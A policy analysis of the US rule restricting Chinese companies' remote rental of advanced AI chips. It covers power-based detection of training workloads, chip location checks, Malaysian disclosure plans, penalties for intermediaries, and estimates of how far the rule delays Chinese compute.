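For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and took 930 five-second recordings covering 17 language models and 25 other tasks. A classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen. The weight update was the easiest part of training to recognise.

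The method closest to what a landlord could use needs only the electricity meter for the whole site. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents software that tracks this rhythm in the power readings as it speeds up and slows down. The software caught at least 96% of undisguised runs in five-minute samples, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second.

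| Study | What it measured | Result without disguise | Result when the researchers disguised training | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Chips' own readings | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% detection for the hardest unfamiliar cases | Nobody can falsify the readings |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Power cable of one chip | 97% accuracy | At least 99% for three disguises; 48–88% for a fourth, or at least 98% with an extra rule | Physical access to the chip |
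| Kimpson and colleagues | Electricity for a whole site | At least 96% detection | 87% of the best-hidden runs within a day | Simulated data; one job uses 90% of the AI power |

Someone who knows what a monitor looks for can weaken any of these signals, but in these studies doing so usually made training slower or more expensive. In a small test, the most effective disguise against the site meter required 93% more computation.

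False alarms are a more ordinary problem. If a provider's honest customers ran inference on 10,000 chips, a 3.06% error rate would wrongly flag about 300 of them at any moment. A 1% error rate on five-minute samples would produce about three false alarms a day at an honest site. Kimpson and colleagues addressed this by combining evidence from many samples, and only three of 2,000 simulated sites with no large training run then set off an alarm in a day. But they warn that some honest work has the same rhythm as training, including bulk testing of finished models and some scientific computing. The gap between training and other work may also narrow as models change, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

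The harder limitation for the remote access rule is that a Japanese bank's training run looks the same as a Beijing laboratory's. The rule applies to D:5 companies whether they train models or run them, so even a classifier that perfectly distinguished training from running would not tell an operator whether it needed a licence. It would not settle whether the recommender exception applies either, because companies train recommender systems too. The classifier is most useful for testing a specific statement. If B said it would only answer customers' questions and its chips have been training a model for three weeks, the operator has a good reason to ask whose model it is.

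### Whole machines and resellers

Monitoring gets weaker as the customer controls more of the equipment. In an ordinary cloud rental, the provider runs the underlying software, so it can read the chips' power and memory use itself. A customer that rents whole physical servers often installs its own operating system, so the provider may have to rely on the customer for those readings or use only what it can measure from outside, such as electricity and network traffic. The 98.2% result would not apply in that case, because it assumes that nobody can alter the readings before the monitor gets them. Providers could still monitor these customers to some extent by reserving a tamper-resistant channel for basic readings, but Rahman and Tajdari say the hardware for this still has to be built.

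When a reseller holds the contract, the operator sees one account, while the reseller has the real users' names, log-ins and support requests. If a reseller with 50 racks gives five to a Chinese company, the operator's bill, the payer and the contract all stay the same. The electricity reading may barely change either, particularly if the five racks were already busy. Kimpson and colleagues tested their method on sites where one job dominated, so it would probably work poorly here. The operator needs the reseller's allocation logs, which is a reason to require them in the contract.

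Building owners see even less. The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a Johor data centre belonging to YTL. According to The Business Times, YTL called suggestions that its data centres had helped transfer Nvidia chips to Chinese customers "completely untrue" and said that it supplied space, power, cooling and connectivity. Both accounts could be accurate, because a landlord that supplies only those things can still have a tenant running chips for a Chinese company.

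### An 18-megawatt tenancy

A landlord or government can still learn something by comparing a tenant's electricity with its purchases and customers. For example, Speedmatrix, a neocloud, rented 18 megawatts from DayOne. If a GB200 rack draws 132 kilowatts, and cooling and other overheads multiply this by 1.3, each rack needs about 172 kilowatts. Under these assumptions, an 18-megawatt tenancy can hold about 105 racks, or 272 million TPP.

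| Assumption | Chips | Aggregate TPP | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 racks; 18 MW includes overheads | 7,560 | 272 million | 23 |
| GB200 racks; 18 MW is for servers alone | 9,792 | 353 million | 29 |
| H100 servers at 1.3 kW per chip; 18 MW includes overheads | About 10,650 | 169 million | 14 |

Tom's Hardware has argued that it is "virtually impossible" to work out the number of chips from electricity use alone, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). The count in the table varies by about 40%, which supports that claim. But in every row the tenancy could exceed the licence threshold many times over, so an official does not need an exact count to know that it matters who the tenant's customers are.

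The next step is to compare the site's capacity with the neocloud's purchases. If invoices show that it bought 140 GB200 racks, 35 more than the site can hold, the extra racks could be in a warehouse, at another site or on their way back to the maker. They would be worth about $121 million at the price in Megaspeed's records. The neocloud should be able to give an address and serial numbers for each extra rack.

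Then the official checks the declared customers against the site's power draw. If the neocloud declares customers for 60 racks and calls the other 45 idle, the site should draw at most about 10.3 megawatts. A meter reading of 17 megawatts would mean that most of the "idle" racks were in use by someone. Those 45 racks amount to 117 million TPP, nearly ten times the threshold. Older servers or an inefficient cooling system might explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it.

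The same arithmetic suggests why officials had questions about Megaspeed, whose imports did not seem to match its declared data centres. At $3.45 million a rack, the $4.6 billion of hardware that Bloomberg counted would buy about 1,330 racks, which would need about 229 megawatts. The company's known tenancies with Bridge and DayOne total 86 megawatts. The gap does not prove smuggling, because Megaspeed also bought other kinds of hardware and reportedly had machines in other buildings.

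Electricity readings are much less useful for finding a small customer. Five GB200 racks would exceed the threshold but draw less than 5% of the 18 megawatts. A D:5 company that took over five racks from another customer would not show up on the landlord's meter.

### Checking where the chips are

Checking where chips are located helps more against smuggling than against remote rental. Avellar and Grunewald describe a method that uses the cryptographic key built into each advanced chip. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a message, the chip replies with proof of its identity, and the server times the exchange. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. A reply that fast to a server in Singapore could rule out Shanghai, which is almost 4,000 kilometres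 away. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of location, because network congestion also causes delays.

Researchers have built a simple version for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own, which it reportedly plans to introduce on Blackwell chips. Avellar and Grunewald put the cost at less than $1 million for the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. The method works only once a chip is installed and connected, so it can't detect diversion during shipping.

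Officials could also choose chips at random and ask a data centre to send them in within a day or two. If 10% of a company's 10,000 chips were missing, a request for 30 would include at least one missing chip about 96% of the time. Only a few chips are away for repair at any time. One study of 1,056 chips found that the owner replaced about 0.45% a year. On-site inspectors can look at far more machines, though Avellar and Grunewald advise them both to read the equipment's labels and to check that it works.

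None of these checks would detect a company in Shanghai using a chip in Johor over a network. Nvidia's visits to Megaspeed had the same limitation.

The Chip Security Act would require some form of checking for advanced chips sent abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that on 3 December the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to include it in the annual defence bill. Congress still has to pass that bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

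Accounts differ on what the act requires. Avellar and Grunewald say it requires location verification. ZDNet Korea reports that the committee's version does not force companies to install tracking technology, and *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes text that lets the Commerce Department choose among several methods, including periodic audits. Rehman, who is not a lawyer, argues that inspections should instead be random, because a company that knows the date can prepare. The department would have up to a year to impose the requirement.

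Companies also disagree about whether tracking is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the act, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's staff had privately said they could track the chips. Foster supports the bill and has nothing in writing, but his claim fits with Nvidia's own work on location software.

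The act's less prominent reporting provision may matter more for contract transfers. ZDNet Korea reports that the Commerce Department would have to write rules for reporting unapproved movements of chips or changes of end user. If the department counts a remote customer as an end user, a novation or resale could become reportable even if no chip moved. If it counts only the company that holds the servers, the reports would leave out most of the transfers relevant to the remote access rule.

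### Reporting to host governments

Host governments can demand records from data centres on their territory without relying on American chip suppliers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposed that large compute providers report the locations of their AI data centres to their own regulators. According to The Vanguard USA, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 12 November 2026 that a new law would require data centres to disclose their electricity use and the number of AI chips they import. Of the 117 projects Malaysia has approved, 55 have started operating.

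Since July 2025, Malaysia has required permits for advanced US chips leaving the country, but it requires no licence to bring them in. Its rules also don't require data centres to name their end users, although people in the industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity serves the Chinese market, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. Officials could do the first half of the comparison above with import figures, but they would need customers' names for the second half, and Johari has said the ministry is still gathering customer information.

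The plan would be much more useful if data centres had to report chip models and serial numbers and officials inspected sites, but Tom's Hardware noted that Johari had not said whether either would happen. Without chip models, a report of 10,000 chips could mean 158 million TPP if they are H100s or 540 million if they are B300s. The disclosure will cover only chips under US export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). That is enough for the US rule, but uncontrolled chips also draw power, which makes the electricity comparison harder.

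Timing is a larger problem. Malaysia's Digital Ministry expects to put its data centre bill to Parliament in 2027, but existing providers need American licences by 17 February. Until the bill becomes law, Malaysia may have little power over remote use. Johari said that if Speedmatrix bought chips for its own use in data centres, "I cannot see what law that we need to use", according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). Malaysia has a reason to move faster, because the US Commerce Department has said it may respond to countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and Entity List designations, according to The Vanguard USA (2026).

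Data centres will object that they promised their customers confidentiality. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told The Star that most Malaysian operators have signed confidentiality agreements, and that those that provide only the building may know little about the end users. Tan recommends a secure reporting system that identifies affected sites without exposing commercial information. A law can override the agreements, but customers still have a legitimate interest in limiting who sees their details, because a rival can infer from the size of a reservation when a company plans to train its next model.

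A report to the government might need to list only the customer's name, its headquarters and ultimate parent, the type and number of chips it can reach, and the dates. None of this requires access to prompts, code or models. Officials could then ask for log-ins and invoices only when the totals do not match. Heim and Egan saw no loss of privacy in monitoring compute figures, because providers already collect them for billing. Their argument is less convincing once the figures go to a government, and the Malaysian government may pass them on. Johari has said that US authorities can always ask his government for confirmation.

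Physical monitoring needs more care than the label "content-agnostic" suggests. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that other researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover parts of models and reconstruct users' text. Their own probe takes ten million readings a second, while a building's meter might take two. Regulators should not install a fast meter where a slow one would provide the information they need.

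Governments also don't reliably share information with each other. The Straits Times reports that Singapore said in November it had received "limited information or assistance" from American officials during its 2025 inquiry into Megaspeed and other companies. If Malaysia collects customers' names and the United States holds the shipping records, neither can complete the comparison alone. They could exchange records only for the sites where the figures disagree, which would protect most customers' privacy and give investigators a much shorter list.

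## Enforcing the rules and measuring what they achieve

Once investigators know who used the chips, they need a penalty that can affect the company responsible, which may be a Malaysian neocloud with no property or staff in the United States. Under the remote access rule, existing providers that miss the February deadline may face "future export restrictions". Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report, lists fines, criminal charges or a place on a US trade blacklist as possible penalties.

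### Which penalties reach a foreign intermediary

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a wilful violation carries a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. Without proving wilfulness, BIS can also impose civil fines of up to $300,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For a $131 million, five-year reservation of 1,000 B200 chips, the maximum could be $262 million. A court might instead use the price of the chips, about $48 million at the rate in Megaspeed's records, which would lower the maximum to $96 million.

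A company without American assets could refuse to pay a US penalty, because foreign courts generally do not collect another government's penalties. Prosecutors have a similar difficulty with managers abroad, since they must wait for them to travel or persuade another country to extradite them. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*, an interview with two former National Security Council officials, cites BNP Paribas. The French bank paid nearly $9 billion in 2014 for breaking US sanctions, largely because it needed access to dollars. The closest equivalent for a neocloud is its need for new chips.

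| Measure | Effect on an intermediary with no US assets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Civil fine | Small, unless it wants to deal with American suppliers again | Hard to collect abroad |
| Prosecution | Managers risk arrest when they travel | Needs an arrest or extradition |
| Entity List | Loses lawful supplies of chips, parts and software under US control | Chips it already has keep working |
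| Suppliers refuse orders | Loses supplies, often sooner than through a listing | Grey-market sellers may still deliver |
| Lenders tighten terms | Risks default on its loans | Affects only companies that borrow |
| Host government acts | Officials can inspect the site or tell landlords to end the lease | Depends on local law and willingness |

The US government can add a company to the Entity List without a trial or any property to seize. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, sometimes joined by the Treasury, decides whom to list. The listing of Megaspeed and the other six companies required a licence for every item subject to the EAR, with a presumption of denial, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). The listing does not state that any diversion happened.

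Chris McGuire, one of the two former officials ChinaTalk interviewed, goes too far in claiming that this listing has "ZERO effect", though his objection has some force. Headtopics' *US-Sanktionen* (2026), a German-language report, says BIS did not apply a provision that would have extended the listing to more foreign-made products, so Megaspeed might still be able to buy chips made in Asia. But other rules already put many Asian-made AI chips under US control, and shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, where BIS listed the seven companies, now generally need a licence. Soon after the listing, DayOne also began moving to end its contracts with Speedmatrix.

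Malaysia's response shows that a host government can reach further than BIS. Its trade ministry told the country's investment agency to notify data centre operators not to host, lease space to or serve the seven companies, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). The notice covers landlords who never handle a chip. It is less clear what Malaysia could do to an operator that ignored it, since the trade minister had struggled to name a law that covered Speedmatrix's use of chips.

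BIS has warned that countries tolerating evasion could face import restrictions, new chip licence requirements or a lower status in the US export control system. It can also temporarily prohibit exports to foreign companies and individuals involved. The threats against countries matter to Malaysia because data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2% of its approved investment in the first nine months of 2026. But measures against a whole country would hurt many businesses that had nothing to do with the violation, so they are a poor response to one dishonest intermediary.

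### The first effects

The largest known cancellation came before the rule, in early November, when Oracle dropped its five-year lease of about 100,000 chips to Tencent after US officials expressed concern. The case is evidence that officials can influence an American company without a formal order, but it doesn't show that the rule works.

After the rule came out, suppliers acted before BIS had penalised anyone. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) cites a report by the Korean outlet Chosun Biz that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four South-East Asian countries. Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that they could not deliver servers already on order. A Maybank analyst told The Straits Times (*Jensen Huang is back*) that at least two of Nvidia's server partners had suspended deliveries. Halting deliveries to a whole region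 also hurts operators that have no Chinese customers.

Some customers and landlords changed their plans too. The Malaysian arm of Damac, a Dubai-based data centre operator, gave up its deposit on a $49 million land deal the day after the rule took effect and four days after announcing the deal. One person familiar with the matter told the Journal that Damac provides Alibaba with infrastructure for Nvidia computing. Damac did not comment, so the link to the rule is an inference from the timing. Aolani, ByteDance's supplier in Malaysia, now wants American companies to make up at least 70% of its customers by mid-2027.

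The research firm SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). At $3 per chip per hour, that would rent about 96,000 B200 chips for five years. Those chips would have roughly the computing power of 218,000 H100s, about 18% of ChinaTalk's estimate of the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. The comparison is rough because some of the business may resume and some may concern data centres that do not exist yet.

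Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that reduced access to compute could make a future Hunyuan model take longer to develop, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might scale back its long-term data centre target. These statements are useful because both companies made them to investors, but they are forecasts.

It is too early to attribute every shortage to the rule. DeepSeek has limited its chatbot since mid-November to save computing power for training, according to *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*, another Journal report, carried by Hindustan Times. But Moonshot had already suspended new subscriptions in July, and engineers at three Chinese developers said that a lack of compute had repeatedly slowed their work over the past year.

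### How BIS has handled licence applications

BIS will decide applications to serve D:5 companies case by case, and data centres with Chinese customers expect few approvals. The best available guide is its record on chip sales, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee released on 19 November. Companies applied to sell 3.4 million advanced chips to Chinese customers between December 2025 and May 2026, and the Commerce Department authorised more than 879,000, or about 26% (Goel, 2026, *Trump admin cleared over 879k AI chip sales to Chinese firms*).

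ChinaTalk reports that ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and that BIS returned every application without action, which left them without licences. Those chips would have added about as much compute as Chinese companies already rent abroad. If BIS also returns remote access applications without action, an operator could apply promptly and still have to drop its Chinese customer on 17 February.

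The approvals are less reassuring about BIS's checks. Dhar reports in *Nvidia asked to sell chips to companies tied to Chinese military* that they included sales involving Maginfra and Beijing New Matrix, whose Chinese offices New York Times reporters had found empty. In April 2026 Nvidia also applied to sell more than 40,000 H200s to a Chinese company with ties to Megaspeed, ten months after putting Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. Every application described the risk of diversion as low. BIS should therefore ask a data centre seeking a remote access licence for company records and allocation logs, and not rely on the data centre's own assessment of its customer.

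Licence figures also overstate what China received. Nvidia says it stopped shipping H200s to China despite holding some licences, and Beijing withheld approval for a shipment of about 600,000 from Hong Kong, according to Reuters.

### ChinaTalk's estimate of the delay

ChinaTalk measures the rule's effect in months of delay. If Chinese companies would have reached an amount of compute in March but now reach it in June, the delay is three months. The model counts only frontier compute, the chips in large clusters. Each additional ten percentage points of rented compute that the rule stops adds a little over a month to the delay at the end of 2028. The headline estimate of six months would therefore mean that the rule stops a bit more than half of the rented compute.

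A simple calculation gives a delay of a similar order of magnitude. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips make up a third of China's frontier compute, or 1.2 million H100 equivalents out of about 3.6 million. If the whole rented pool became unavailable at once, the remaining 2.4 million would have to grow by half to make up the loss. That would take a year if compute grew by 50% a year, or about seven months if it doubled every year. Extending ChinaTalk's ratio to the whole pool implies a delay of around 11 months.

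The share of rented compute that the rule actually stops is the model's largest uncertainty and explains about half the spread in its results. It depends on three unknowns:

- Scope is the share of rented compute that the rule covers. ChinaTalk thinks it covers nearly all the visible rented frontier compute, unless BIS reads the recommender exception broadly.
- Approvals are the rentals that BIS licenses.
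- Leakage is the compute that still reaches Chinese companies without permission, for instance through an unnoticed intermediary.

The illustrative cases below multiply the three together and assume 1.1 months of delay for every ten points.

| Case | Covered by the rule | Of that, licensed | Of the rest, leaked | Rented compute stopped | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict enforcement | 95% | 10% | 10% | 77% | 8.5 months |
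| Moderate enforcement | 95% | 25% | 25% | 53% | 6 months |
| Broad recommender exception | 60% | 25% | 25% | 34% | 4 months |
| Broad exception and weak enforcement | 60% | 50% | 40% | 18% | 2 months |

Estimates of how much AI computing power China rents differ. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in October that remote access supplied 24% of China's AI computing power, while Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, puts it at about 30%. ChinaTalk's figure is a fifth, although it still used two-fifths in its interview about the rule. If the rule stopped the same proportion of rentals, a larger rented share would mean a longer delay.

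Before the rule, the Institute for Progress also expected the rented pool to grow from about one million H100 equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. On this forecast, much of the benefit would come from preventing new rentals. That would help enforcement, because a supplier can refuse a new order more easily than BIS can find a hidden user of chips that are already running.

The compute delay alone does not show how far the rule sets back Chinese models. ChinaTalk notes that the gap in capability is probably narrower than the gap in compute, because Chinese developers can learn from earlier American work, distil American models or use stolen weights. Researchers in both countries put the American lead in models at roughly six months, but ChinaTalk's six-month estimate of the compute delay cannot simply be added to it. ChinaTalk's model of the delay also leaves out any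 benefit to American companies that take over the empty data centres.

Smuggling is the biggest complication. SemiAnalysis claims that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. If that figure includes cooling, it represents roughly 0.9 to 1.4 million H100 equivalents, depending on the chip model, which is about as much compute as Chinese companies rent. The Institute for Progress also found smuggling and renting similar in size, with smuggling at 22% of China's AI compute.

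SemiAnalysis bases part of its case on trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports exporting to China, mainly because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where they are first shipped. Nanos and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary servers account for some of the gap. They infer that servers from Malaysia and Indonesia contain AI chips because they average $350,000 to $450,000 each. These prices are good evidence of expensive hardware but do not show who broke the law.

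The rule could make smuggling worse. Operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and industry officials told the Journal that some small companies might find it more profitable to smuggle them into China. A Chinese developer would then own the chips instead of renting them, and no provider could cut it off. When an operator loses its Chinese customer, BIS should therefore check where the chips go as well as whether the customer has left.

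### Weak points and the replies to them

McGuire warns that if BIS applies the recommender exception broadly, it could become "a loophole you can drive a Mack truck through". ByteDance, probably DayOne's largest customer, recommends videos and trains AI models. A US official told the Journal that applicants must show that a data centre serves only commercial work that does not threaten national security. BIS could tighten that test by requiring separate clusters for recommender systems and inspecting their job records. Without these checks, BIS would rely largely on the customer's description of its own work.

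A Chinese company can still rent chips in the United States. McGuire predicts that rentals will move from Johor to Northern Virginia, a major data centre hub, and argues that the Commerce Department already has the authority to stop this. ChinaTalk expects the government to clarify the point. In *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, King (2026) estimates that renting even a modest share of US cloud compute could raise China's AI compute by more than 60%. King puts China's own compute at less than 5% of America's, so an increase of that size would take about 3% of the American total.

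The move would probably be smaller than McGuire fears, because American companies are short of data centre space themselves and US officials can demand records from an operator in Virginia much more easily than from one in Johor. Industry insiders told the Journal that Chinese companies were exploring data centres in the United States and Europe through local firms without obvious Chinese ties, but that large enough clusters would be hard to find. Still, the use of such firms suggests that the loophole needs closing soon, before the real users become harder to trace.

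BIS's limited capacity affects both licensing and inspections. According to ChinaTalk, BIS's processing times have risen sharply in recent years. Slow decisions may help the government in the short run, since an operator cannot lawfully start a large new rental while it waits. But they also put honest applicants at a disadvantage and give others a reason not to apply.

Export control officers, who inspect foreign sites from US embassies, are scarcer still. Only eight worked worldwide in 2025, one of them covering all of South-East Asia. The number should reach 20 by the end of 2026, including new officers in Malaysia and Thailand, and could reach 65 a year later if Congress approves the money. Their inspections can produce strong evidence. In December 2025 an officer asked to see a company's Nvidia servers in a South-East Asian warehouse and, according to an indictment, staff presented dummy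 machines bearing stickers from the real ones. Prosecutors allege that the company had sent at least $510 million of servers to China. But inspections, like other checks on a chip's location, do not reveal who uses it remotely.

Political will may matter more than staff. President Trump helped Jensen Huang return as Nvidia's chief executive a week after BIS released the rule. Julian Gewirtz, the other former official in ChinaTalk's interview, said that Trump had seemed largely unaware of the rule the day it was released. The government's policy is also in tension with itself, because it approved the sale of 879,000 chips to China, about 1,160 times the number that a Chinese company may rent abroad without a licence. The Commerce Department replies that its January rule put significant national security conditions on those sales. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, expects "a pretty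 big shift" even from half-hearted enforcement, and the reaction of banks and server makers so far supports this.

The oldest objection is that controls push China to make its own chips. In *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips* (Pak, 2026), Haishi Li, an economist at Hong Kong University, said the restrictions would slow Chinese AI companies but were "great news" for Chinese chipmakers. Huang has long argued that China should stay dependent on American technology. Mike Kuiken, vice-chair of a congressional commission on China, replies that sales would not keep China dependent because Beijing has already decided to build or steal the technology.

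Chinese chips cannot make up the shortfall quickly. Huawei planned to make about 750,000 of its latest chips this year, far fewer than customers want, and SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, is running at 98% of capacity. Some buyers face waits of more than a year. The remote access rule also tightened controls on chips that Chinese companies design and have made abroad, and TSMC and Samsung have paused some shipments to ByteDance and Baidu, according to the Financial Times. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told Pak that domestic supply could begin to improve next year. DeepSeek is reportedly training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei chips. If that works, it would suggest that the rule's benefits could shrink faster than a forecast based on today's supply implies.

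### Where governments and companies stand

The US administration is divided over these restrictions. The Bureau of Industry and Security described its own rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips* cites a Politico report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent pushed the rule through. Officials also disagreed over how to deal with Megaspeed. The Commerce Department defends its record and says it closely follows national security regulations in licensing.

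Members of Congress from both parties want tighter controls, but they differ in how they judge the Commerce Department. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, said the rule showed that America was "serious about closing dangerous export control loopholes", according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, accused the department of doing too little and said Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's inaction had undermined national security. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released the licensing data and asked BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, to testify, according to Eastland and Ford's *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*.

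Nvidia says that all its shipments were legal and that its licences came with strict conditions and limited volumes. AMD also says it complies with US export law. Aolani welcomes the new rules and expects more American companies to rent in South-East Asia, but it probably needs a licence to keep serving ByteDance, so it has little choice but to welcome them.

Malaysia's trade ministry says the country "will not allow itself to be used as a channel to circumvent export controls". Malaysia is also trying to protect the investment it receives from both the United States and China. The United States is its largest foreign investor, with about 60 billion ringgit, while China and Singapore have each invested around 38 billion.

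China's Foreign Ministry called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction". Its Ministry of Commerce said the United States had interfered in normal trade between Chinese and foreign companies, and threatened countermeasures if the restrictions continue, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*. A scholar who advises the Chinese government on AI was more relaxed, telling The Straits Times that the curbs gave China "a window period to grow ourselves". China could retaliate by restoring the rare earth export restrictions it suspended under the trade truce, and that possibility may influence how strictly Washington enforces the rule after 17 February.
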